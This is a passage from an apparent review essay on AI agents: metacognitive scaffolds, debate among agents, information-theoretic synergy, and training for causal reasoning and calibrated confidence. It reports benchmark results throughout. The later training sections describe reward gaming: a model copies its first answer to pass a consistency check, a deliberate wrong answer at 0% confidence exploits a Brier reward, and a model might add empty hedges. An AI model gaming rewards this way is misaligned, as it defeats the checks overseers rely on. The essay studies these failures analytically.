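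Its "workers" do the task, and a controller decides what they should work on. The controller and the workers use the same language model. The controller repeats four stages:

1. Assess: judge the latest results and update a short account of progress.
2. Propose: list possible next steps, without considering the remaining budget.
3. Evaluate: choose the step that seems most worth its cost.
4. Dispatch: write instructions for the workers and select which earlier results they should see.

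The full results stay in a memory that the controller can consult. Dahal and colleagues compared this system with a Direct Control Agent, which has the same workers and the same limit on model calls. The Direct Control Agent makes each decision in a single call, after reading the whole history of the task. Each table cell gives the Direct Control Agent's score, then the Meta-Reasoning Agent's, in percent.

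| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs (IMO ProofBench-Advanced) | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Long chains of reasoning (LongCoT-mini) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| Rebuilding programs (ProgramBench) | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

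Several of these gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the same system is unlikely to have won all 12 comparisons by chance. On ProgramBench, the Meta-Reasoning Agent also beat two commercial coding agents that used the same models. OpenAI's Codex scored 58.0% with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 65.5% with Opus 4.8.

The two systems had the same computation limit but used different amounts of it. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the Direct Control Agent used about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used at least 89%. When the limit was 400 calls, both scored about 64%. The large gain therefore appeared only when the Meta-Reasoning Agent made several times as many calls. Deciding to keep working is itself metacognitive control, so the comparison still has some meaning, but a simple rule against stopping early might have produced part of the gain.

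More work isn't the whole explanation, however. With Opus 4.8, the Direct Control Agent went from 376 calls to 768 as its limit rose, but its score increased only from 62.7% to 65.3%. At the lowest limit, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored only 56.6%, probably because its controller used calls that the workers needed.

The Meta-Reasoning Agent was also better than its workers at recognizing good work. Dahal and colleagues compared each worker's stated confidence in a result with the controller's verdict on it. For Gemini's proofs, the workers' confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance, while the controller's verdicts reached 0.88. The difference was smaller for the other two models and almost disappeared for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini.

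Since the controller and the workers are the same model, the improvement must come from how the system uses it. The controller reads finished work in a new call, can compare several attempts, and has instructions to look for gaps in every step. But nobody tested a single copy of Gemini with one finished proof and the same critical instructions. If it also reached 0.88, the model would already have the ability, and the scaffold would only be helping the model use it.

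Better judgment did not always lead to better final answers. With Gemini on LongCoT-mini, the Direct Control Agent was slightly better than the Meta-Reasoning Agent at choosing among its final candidates. The Meta-Reasoning Agent also did worse on chess problems, and in the attempts that Dahal and colleagues examined, extra checking seemed to make it abandon correct answers.

Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the four stages, the short account of progress and the controller's access to memory together. They would have to remove each one separately to tell which of them produced the gains.

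### A scaffold written for each task

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, an agent that writes its own scaffold for each task, a short program that breaks the task into steps. Each step can be ordinary code, a question to a language model or a call to another copy of DOLORES. For example, to find which volleyball court in the "City by the Bay" has hosted the most matches with a tie-break, it might ask the language model which city this is, send copies of itself to find the courts and their match scores, and use code to pick the court with the most tie-breaks.

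The researchers compared DOLORES with four established scaffolds on four benchmarks, using three open models from 2024 and 2025. DOLORES scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and beat the strongest competitor by 24.8% on average. But it used 12.9 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers ran the best competitor on each benchmark 3 to 10 times, until it had used about as many tokens as DOLORES, and took its most common answer. They also tested DOLORES without the worked examples in its instructions. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-32B, out of 100.

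| Benchmark | Best competitor, one run | Best competitor, repeated runs | DOLORES | DOLORES without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | 31.3 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 4.1 |
| PhantomWiki | 26.6 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 11.3 |
| DeepSearchQA | 15.5 | 15.9 | 24.1 | 13.9 |
| Oolong-real | 7.2 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

DOLORES keeps a clear lead on PhantomWiki and Oolong-real. Its leads on SynthWorlds and DeepSearchQA may not be real, because the SynthWorlds lead is less than a point and the competitor on DeepSearchQA had scored 23.0 in an earlier run.

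Without its examples, DOLORES lost about 70% of its score on average and fell below the competitor in every comparison. The researchers wrote these examples themselves. For each benchmark, they invented two or three similar tasks, wrote down how they would solve them, and turned these solutions into five to ten examples. When they replaced the examples with general principles for breaking up a task, scores were even lower than with no guidance.

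DOLORES's designers conclude that current models need people to work out how to break up a task. Some of the performance lost without the examples may instead be due to formatting errors, because the examples also show the agent how to write its programs in the required format. Still, DOLORES seems to owe much of its metacognition to its designers, who acknowledge that it needs new examples to handle a new field that requires very different methods.

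### What a fair test requires

A fair test has to give every system the same amount of computation, including the calls made by monitors and controllers, and measure what each system uses. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 89 command-line tasks. The models solved an average of 68.2% with a minimal scaffold and one attempt, and 72.3% when they made five attempts and chose the best one themselves. When they instead spent a similar budget on repeatedly improving the scaffold, they solved 67.4%. A study that compared an elaborate scaffold only with a single attempt could wrongly credit the scaffold with gains that came from the extra computation.

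Researchers also have to remove each component separately and test the remaining combinations. Where possible, they should replace a component with a dummy that does similar work but provides no useful information, like the random retries that Cao and colleagues used. For the blicket machine, a dummy monitor could announce rule changes at random. If it helped as much as the real monitor, the benefit would come from reminding the agent to keep testing, not from detecting a change.

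Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, used such controls on small neural networks that learned to find food and avoid predators in a simulated world. Xie added three self-monitoring components, including one that estimated the agent's confidence. The components gave no significant benefit over 20 training runs. The confidence estimates hardly varied, and changing them hardly affected the agent's actions.

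Xie then rewired the agent so that its decisions depended on these components. The rewired agent seemed to do better than the version that ignored them (p = 0.06), but it did no better than an agent without self-monitoring. An agent with a larger ordinary network in place of these components performed about as well. These agents were tiny and contained no language model, but the same could happen to a server agent whose scaffold collects a confidence rating that nothing uses.

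The results also need checking on several models, because a scaffold can make a weaker model perform worse. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a Qwen model without special training solved 31 of 100 new puzzles in a plain loop but 18 with a more elaborate scaffold.

Finally, the tasks should include some that the designers did not foresee. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of unfamiliar games, warns that the score of a scaffold built for those games measures its designers' intelligence. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, also recommends testing them on new tasks and in other fields. Wang and colleagues had models improve a scaffold on 45 command-line tasks, but its average score on 34 others stayed at 63.2%.

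In a fair version of the blicket experiment, someone who had never seen the monitors would decide how the machine changes. For example, an object might stop working if it stays on the machine too long. None of the four monitors checks for this, so an agent that discovered it would have to come up with the hypothesis on its own.

Agents can also build their own components, which avoids the objection that people supplied the answer. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models wrote a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, practised on five games and revised the scaffold twice. Their scores on other games rose by an average of 2.8 points after the revisions (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4), so the revisions may not have helped.

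Wang and colleagues found much larger gains when agents could revise their scaffold during the scored game. Over 25 games, with the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for exploring the games, including one for comparing successive images. On one game, Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 when it could write tools, but revising only its memory did not help.

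These tools come closer to emergence than the blicket monitors do, because nobody wrote them in advance. Comparing images before and after an action is also a simple way to find out what the action does. Terra could not do nearly as well on that game without the tools, though one could still give the model all the credit, since it wrote them, starting from a scaffold that people built. It is still unclear whether Terra had become better at discovering causes or had only built something that worked in one game. Testing it on a new game, with and without the tools it had already written, would help to show which.

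## When is a group of agents more than the sum of its members?

People sometimes decide better in pairs than alone, and psychologists know fairly well why. Groups of AI agents might benefit in the same way. Miehling and colleagues, for example, expect agents to judge their own reliability better if they share their confidence.

### Two people who share their confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays, one after the other. Each display had six striped patches, and one patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person decided alone which display contained the odd patch. If the partners disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

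The researchers measured sensitivity (s) by how sharply the answers changed with the contrast difference. They then compared four accounts of what partners tell each other. The last two columns of the table show what each account predicts for two equal partners and for two very unequal ones.

| What the partners share | Sensitivity of the pair | Partners with 1 and 1 | Partners with 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
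| Only their choices, with a coin toss if they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Only their choices, and they learn whom to follow | The larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Their choices and their confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| What they saw and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

In the third account, confidence is the strength of a person's impression relative to their own noise. When partners add their confidence, their sensitivities add too, while their independent noise grows only by a factor of √2. But partners can't tell from confidence how noisy the other person is, so a poor observer's random impressions carry as much weight as a good observer's. The pair does worse than its better member if the weaker one has less than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity.

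The confidence account fitted the results best. Pairs with similar sensitivity beat their better member. When the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display, this benefit disappeared, and most pairs below the 41% threshold did worse than their better member. The benefit also disappeared when partners could share only their choices, even though they learned the right answer every time. Partners who could talk but never learned the right answer still benefited, so a pair can correct some of its errors without outside feedback.

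Some of this benefit doesn't require a conversation. *Does interaction matter?* describes an algorithm that picks the more confident person's answer, which can beat both individuals. This only works when confidence is a good guide to accuracy. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Koriat found in later experiments that people keep relying on confidence when it is misleading, and pairs then do worse than individuals.

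Sharing confidence also helps less if the partners tend to make the same errors, as two agents built on one language model probably do. If the partners' noise has correlation ρ, the formula becomes (s₁ + s₂)/√(2(1 + ρ)). Two partners who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach a joint sensitivity of 1.15 when the correlation is 0.5, and only 1.03 when it is 0.9.

### Agents that discuss their answers

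Several systems have agents share their confidence. The prompts in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) tell each agent to attach a score from 0 to 100 to its answer and to examine other agents' low-scoring answers more closely. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) combines two agents' answers and confidence from before and after a round of discussion. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that stating confidence doesn't guarantee that other agents will use it well, and trains agents to state their own confidence and use other agents' confidence well.

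These methods can work only if an agent's statements depend on its evidence. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet an agent's final choice matched its first in more than 92% of comparisons. The questions had no right answers, so the agents may have had no good reason to change their minds. But if one server agent tells another that it strongly agrees with a diagnosis, its statement may reflect its instructions more than the log.

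Agents that debate questions with right answers do better than one agent answering once, but *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that they do no better than a vote among independent answers. The paper tested 23 small models in groups of three that debated for three rounds. Debate raised accuracy over a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common sense. Because each debate produces nine answers, the paper also tested taking the most common of nine independent answers from each model. This vote did as well as debate on mathematics and general knowledge, and beat it by 2.3 points on common sense. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, because the agents kept rereading each other's messages.

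Other studies show the same pattern. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalysed nine of them in *PACE*. In one, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among the five agents' first answers, before discussion, 74.7%. Debate therefore lost part of the benefit of asking five agents, although it would seem to have helped if compared only with a single answer.

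Across the studies, groups did better than a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they no longer did better when the single agent could also answer several times. Against such stronger baselines, groups were 4.2 percentage points worse on average. This average is weak evidence about agent groups in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems.

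A simple model explains how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose each round corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. A group that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 55%, because it gains 10 points and loses 5. A group that starts at 80% falls to 76%, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. In general, if a round corrects a share c of wrong answers and spoils a share w of right ones, it helps only when accuracy starts below

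c / (c + w),

which is 67% in this example. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this threshold on the assumption that c and w stay the same however many of an agent's peers are right. Real agents probably violate it, since a large majority is more persuasive than one dissenter.

Discussion can also make wrong answers look more trustworthy. In an experiment with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debates ended with all five agents agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions. Five independent attempts all gave the same wrong answer for 2.4%. An engineer who treated unanimous agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled much more often after a debate.

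In the same experiment, debate was right 56.7% of the time, while a vote among 16 independent answers was right 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. As a control, some agents received messages about unrelated questions instead of their peers' arguments. They still scored 55.0%, so the content of the arguments seems to have made little difference.

### One agent with the same budget

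Besides voting, another alternative to a group is a single agent that thinks for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five multi-agent designs that had the same total number of reasoning tokens, using questions that required combining several facts.

Their theoretical argument is that messages between agents can't add information, by the data processing inequality. If an agent knows C and writes a message M based on C, then M can't contain more information about the right answer than C does. One agent that knows everything could therefore in principle do at least as well as a group that passes summaries around. But a language model may overlook something in a long text, and Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive when this happens often. The argument also covers only information, so two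 agents with identical information may still solve a problem that one of them missed, because they do more computation.

With 500 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% accuracy, and debate, the best group design, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but that budget leaves hardly any room for reasoning. At larger budgets, a single agent was always the best system or statistically tied with it. The models were from 2025 or earlier.

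Groups may help more on tasks that involve using tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a rule of thumb that coordination helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts when it succeeds more often. This would make sense if strong agents have more right answers to lose. The rule correctly predicted whether the best group design would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination had only 20 tasks.

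Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team of three in about 7,950 simulated conversations. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another operated the database and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi limited how much text the team could generate, based on how much the single agent had used.

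The team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95% interval 12 to 44 points lower). In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens. The team also made no fewer wrongful changes to the database, although preventing them was the main reason for using several agents.

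However, the team had an avoidable handicap. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planning agent's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi prepared a corrected version but did not run the full test on it. The result is therefore good evidence that dividing a job among agents can destroy information, but weaker evidence against teams in general. The choice of simulated customer also mattered. In one case, changing the model that played the customer turned a tie with the single agent into a 10-point win for the team.

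### When the members know different things

A group should have its best chance of being more than the sum of its members when no member has all the information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five agents choose among four candidates. Every agent saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. Six other criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them.

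| Who decided | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One agent that saw all the criteria | 92.5% |
| A random guess | 25.0% |
| Five agents after a debate | 18.2% |
| Five agents that voted without talking | 7.7% |

Talking helped, but the debating group still did worse than chance and used about 30 times as many tokens as the single agent that saw everything. The agents rarely shared what they knew, and every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of tasks. Agents that favoured the wrong candidate abandoned it 4.4% of the time when their four peers also favoured it, but 63% of the time when they received irrelevant messages instead, so agreement seems to have kept them in error. Human groups have a similar weakness, which psychologists have studied since the 1980s. The experiment used a single small model, and stronger ones may share information much better.

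Sajjadi Mohammadabadi writes that communication can also help when there is an outside check, such as a program that tests the proposed answer, or when members make different errors. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, groups of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for groups of identical models.

Unequal members don't always make a group worse, although the formula for human pairs might suggest they do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tested leaderless groups that mixed strong and weak models. These groups scored 0.53 with OpenAI models and 0.47 with Anthropic models, while groups of only strong models scored 0.50 and 0.37. With Google's models, the mixed groups did slightly worse, at 0.42 against 0.43. Having members that make different errors doesn't guarantee a more accurate group either. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with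 a Qwen model, their errors became less correlated, but the accuracy of their vote hardly changed.

Communication also gives errors a way to spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error like an infection. At each step, a share δ of the agents in error recover, and β measures how easily an error passes along one connection. Early on, the number of agents in error is multiplied at each step by approximately

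(1 − δ) + β × ρ(A),

where ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. If ten agents all read each other's messages, ρ(A) is 9, but if they form a ring in which each reads only its two neighbours, it is 2. With δ = 0.3 and β = 0.05, errors grow by 15% per step in the fully connected group and shrink by 20% per step in the ring. The same connections also carry corrections, so cutting them isn't always an improvement.

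### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

A group that beats a single agent may simply have had more attempts. Researchers can use information theory to find out whether the group's success depends on combining what its members know. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

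Suppose two servers exchange data and crash if they run different versions of a program. A coin toss for each server decides whether it runs version 0 or version 1. One agent knows the first server's version, and another knows the second's. In logic, this crash condition is called an exclusive-or because it is met when exactly one of the servers runs version 1.

| First server | Second server | Result |
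|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Works |
| 0 | 1 | Crashes |
| 1 | 0 | Crashes |
| 1 | 1 | Works |

The chance of a crash is one half whether the first server runs version 0 or version 1, so the first agent has 0 bits of information about the crash. The second agent also has 0 bits. Together, the agents have 1 bit, which is enough to know for certain whether the servers will crash. This is synergy, information that several sources carry jointly and none carries alone.

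Two simple changes to the example produce the other kinds of information. If the crash depended only on the first server, the first agent would have 1 bit of unique information. If, in addition, both agents knew the first server's version, that bit would be redundant, because either agent could supply it. Partial information decomposition, introduced by Williams and Beer in 2010, divides the total into these kinds:

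I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy.

The exclusive-or of three random bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A researcher who looked only at pairs of these bits would find no information about the result.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used this method on groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

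Suppose ten agents must make guesses that add up to 205, and each searches by halving the remaining range. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, which is too high, and then 12, for a total of 120, which is too low. Eventually they get stuck between 20 and 21, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. To win, some agents have to guess higher than others, for example five guessing 20 and five guessing 21.

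Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, an occupation and a personality. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to adapt to it.

Riedl used three main measures:

- Pair synergy is the information that two agents' current guesses carry jointly, but not separately, about their next guesses.
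- The whole-group measure takes how well the group's current error predicts its next error, and subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts it alone. A positive value suggests that the whole contains information that the parts don't.
- The three-agent measure is how well any three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and how much of this the best pair among them already provides.

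Such measures can be positive by accident, so Riedl compared them with shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any lasting roles but keeps the round's total. Shuffling blocks of rounds disrupts how agents respond to each other over time. As another control, Riedl used simulated agents that mechanically halve the range without coordinating.

| Result for GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
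|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-group measure above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| A third agent adds to the best pair | Slightly | No | No |

About 5% of groups would show significant pair synergy by chance. Agents with personas also differed from each other more consistently (one might always guess low, for instance), and the third prompt strengthened these differences. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

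The evidence that a group of agents can be more than the sum of its members is mixed. The groups whose agents thought about others were the most predictable, but the third agent added nothing to the best pair, so their coordination was largely redundant. On the whole-group measure, only 3.5% of individual groups had significant results, fewer than expected by chance. The result is positive only when all the groups are analysed together.

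The three prompts also led to similar success rates with GPT-4.1. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014). This fits Riedl's view that a good group needs a common goal as well as different roles. However, success itself affects the measurements, because groups that solve the game quickly have less time to develop coordination, and the analysis had to work around this serious problem.

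Four other models played 100 games with each prompt. The table shows how often the groups won.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas raised every model's success rate, but thinking about the other agents raised it further only for Llama 3.1 70B, by just 2 points. Qwen's agents often got stuck in loops reasoning about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

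Riedl's experiment tests whether agents that have to work separately can develop complementary behaviour, and it seems that they sometimes do. Riedl doesn't claim that the groups beat a single agent, and they almost certainly wouldn't, because one agent that could guess the total itself would need at most nine guesses to find any number from 0 to 500.

### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

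Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want to make this approach the general standard. They argue that researchers studying language model internals, groups of agents, and human-AI collaboration use "emergence" and "synergy" to mean different things, so nobody can compare or properly dispute their claims. Under their proposal, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task, which makes claims of emergence falsifiable.

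They also present the proposal as a way around an older dispute. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones have. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that a sudden jump in scores can be an artefact of the metric. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number, and larger models get each digit right with probability 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. If only a completely correct number counts, their scores are 3%, 35% and 90%, which looks like a sudden new ability. The share of correct digits rises much more smoothly.

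Riedl and Rosas's criterion requires the researcher to choose an outcome, as they acknowledge in their paper. Their claim that the criterion, unlike the older one, does not depend on how one scores performance is therefore only partly true. Suppose a server update goes through two independent checks, each of which passes half the time. A common definition gives 0.5 bits of synergy if the outcome is whether both checks pass, 1 bit if it is the number of checks that pass, and none if it is the result of the first check alone.

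The criterion also doesn't settle the older dispute between Wei and Schaeffer over how an ability changes from smaller to larger models. That dispute is closer to emergence in the training sense, while information decomposition describes how the parts of one system combine, which is emergence in the system sense.

Researchers also define synergy in different ways. The equation above has four unknown quantities, but the mutual informations that researchers can calculate provide only three independent constraints, so they have to define one of the quantities separately. In the example where both checks must pass, the two results together carry 0.81 bits about the outcome, and each alone carries 0.31. The common definition takes the smaller individual amount as the redundancy, which leaves 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits of synergy. It therefore implies that the two checks share 0.31 bits of redundant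 information, even though they are independent. Another definition counts only what one could learn from a signal that reveals nothing about either check separately, and gives 0.31 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose and recommend reporting more than one.

Good estimates also need a lot of data. The number of terms grows so quickly that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more parts, so Riedl analysed ten agents in pairs and threes. Even for pairs, if each guess is recorded only as high or low, two agents' current and next guesses can combine in 16 ways. A 15-round game provides 14 observations to estimate how often each combination occurs. With so little data, estimates of information tend to be too high.

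The shuffled data help correct this, but the conclusions still depend on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed simple trends over time, there was pair synergy under the plain and persona prompts but not when agents thought about others. When Riedl instead corrected for what the mechanical agents would do, only groups that thought about others showed synergy. Riedl considers the second test stricter, but a robust effect should appear under the same prompts in both tests.

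The definition also counts some cases that are hardly emergent. If an AI's hint leads a person to an answer they already half knew, Riedl and Rosas call the result synergy, because the answer appeared only when the two worked together. By this standard, the blicket monitors could count as producing emergence whenever they prompted the language model to do something it could already do alone.

Even a perfect measurement of synergy wouldn't show causal reasoning. In the two-server example, the agents' information has 1 bit of synergy about the crash whether or not either agent understands why the servers crash. Synergy calculated from records also belongs to Pearl's level of association, so it can't show what would prevent the crashes. Riedl and Rosas recommend interventions for causal claims, such as randomly assigning prompts to groups or removing a part. These interventions can show what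 causes the synergy, but not whether the group itself reasons about causes.

Synergy also isn't metacognition, because it doesn't measure whether a group's confidence matches its accuracy. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with Llama, debate made this match worse, raising the expected calibration error to 0.271 from 0.079 for five independent answers.

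## Can training produce these abilities?

Scaffolds and groups mostly help a language model use abilities it already has, while training changes the model itself. Developers can give a model thousands of problems that require some ability, reward the right answers and hope that the ability carries over to other problems. It may not, because the model can often earn the reward in an easier way. A server agent rewarded for admitting doubt might learn to judge its diagnoses better, or it might just learn to write "I may be wrong" in every report.

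### Causal reasoning from invented worlds

Correct answers to causal questions are scarce, because experiments cost money and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) avoid this problem by writing small invented worlds as computer programs. Each program computes every variable from its causes and some background conditions. They answer a question about an intervention by running the program with a variable forced to a new value. For a counterfactual, they first search for background conditions that reproduce what happened, then run the program again with the change.

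GPT-5 wrote most of these worlds, adding one variable at a time up to ten. In the training worlds, the variables have meaningless four-letter names, so general knowledge doesn't help. For each question, the model in training, Qwen2.5-3B, has to predict all the variables, which makes lucky guesses rare. The researchers then train it on its own correct solutions. Training starts with two-variable worlds and moves on to four, six and eight variables, and at each level the improved model writes the solutions for the next round. With the same number of questions, this progression worked better than using only the smallest worlds or only the largest.

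The table shows the share of questions about new worlds that each model answered correctly on its first attempt.

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before this training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after this training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without this training | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

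The training included no medical variables, so the 13-point gain on medical worlds is transfer, although it is only about half the gain on worlds with meaningless names. A newer and slightly larger model did better on the medical worlds without this training. The trained model also improved on medical worlds described in prose instead of code, and on problems from independent benchmarks, so it had learned more than how to follow one kind of program.

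These tests don't cover causal discovery, because every question includes the complete causal model. A server agent with this training might be better at tracing a change through a diagram of the company's programs, but would have had no practice working out the diagram. On counterfactual questions, if several background conditions fit the facts, the checker accepts any answer that one of them would produce. The AI model therefore learns to give a possible answer even when the right response is that the facts don't settle the question.

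### Changing a premise and changing it back

In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a check called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes one of the question's premises and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. It passes if the first and third answers agree.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. The model correctly answers that 25 are OLED. It then changes the problem so that a promotion sells five more smart TVs while the total stays at 40, which leaves 20 OLED sets. The model passes because it gets 25 again when it removes the promotion.

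Now suppose another model always leaves out the analog sets. Its answers are 30, 25 and 30, so it also passes. A model that made this mistake on every question would score 100% for consistency and 0% for accuracy. Lin and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they want to measure causal reasoning separately from getting the facts right. But a model that did no causal reasoning, ignoring the promotion and answering 25 three times, would also pass because nothing checks the middle answer.

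The check can also be used as a filter, where the model tries again until its first and third answers agree, or as a reward in training. Both uses raised accuracy on most school mathematics problems with altered premises, and training worked slightly better than filtering. On altered programming problems, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. The filter needed about four attempts on average, while the methods it beat made one, so some of its benefit may come from the extra attempts.

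Using the check as a reward can encourage the model to cheat, because it can see its first answer while writing the third and copy it. Lin and colleagues found an example when they deliberately trained a small Llama model for too long. The puzzle was about a man who reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than someone else, and whose age otherwise counts as 0. The right answer was 0, but the model answered 55. Its third question failed to undo the change it had made, yet it answered 55 again and passed the check. Stopping training early reduces this problem. Hiding the first answer would prevent direct copying but take more computation.

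There is also no evidence yet that the training carries over to new questions. The researchers trained each model on the same batches of questions they used to test it, though without the answers. They did not report how a model trained on one batch performed on another.

### A reward for honest confidence

Developers usually train models to reason by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this encourages guessing. "I don't know" scores 0, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right is always worth making. The model also loses nothing by claiming to be 99% sure of its guess.

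The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts, makes such claims costly. Let p be the model's stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

1 − (p − y)².

If the answer has a probability q of being right, the average reward is

1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The model controls only p, and the last term is smallest when p = q, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right. With a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.76 if it states 60% and 0.60 if it states 100%. The square is essential because if the reward were 1 minus the plain distance between p and y, the same model would average 0.52 for stating 60% and 0.60 for stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate.

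This reward has a loophole, because a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence earns a full point. Damani and colleagues close it by rewarding correctness as well:

y − (p − y)².

A model with honest confidence now earns q² on average, which is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0 for a deliberate mistake. It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but it can't replace the Brier score here because the 60% answer would earn −0.07 and the deliberate mistake would earn more.

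The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on six other sets of questions covering subjects such as science, mathematics and trivia.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
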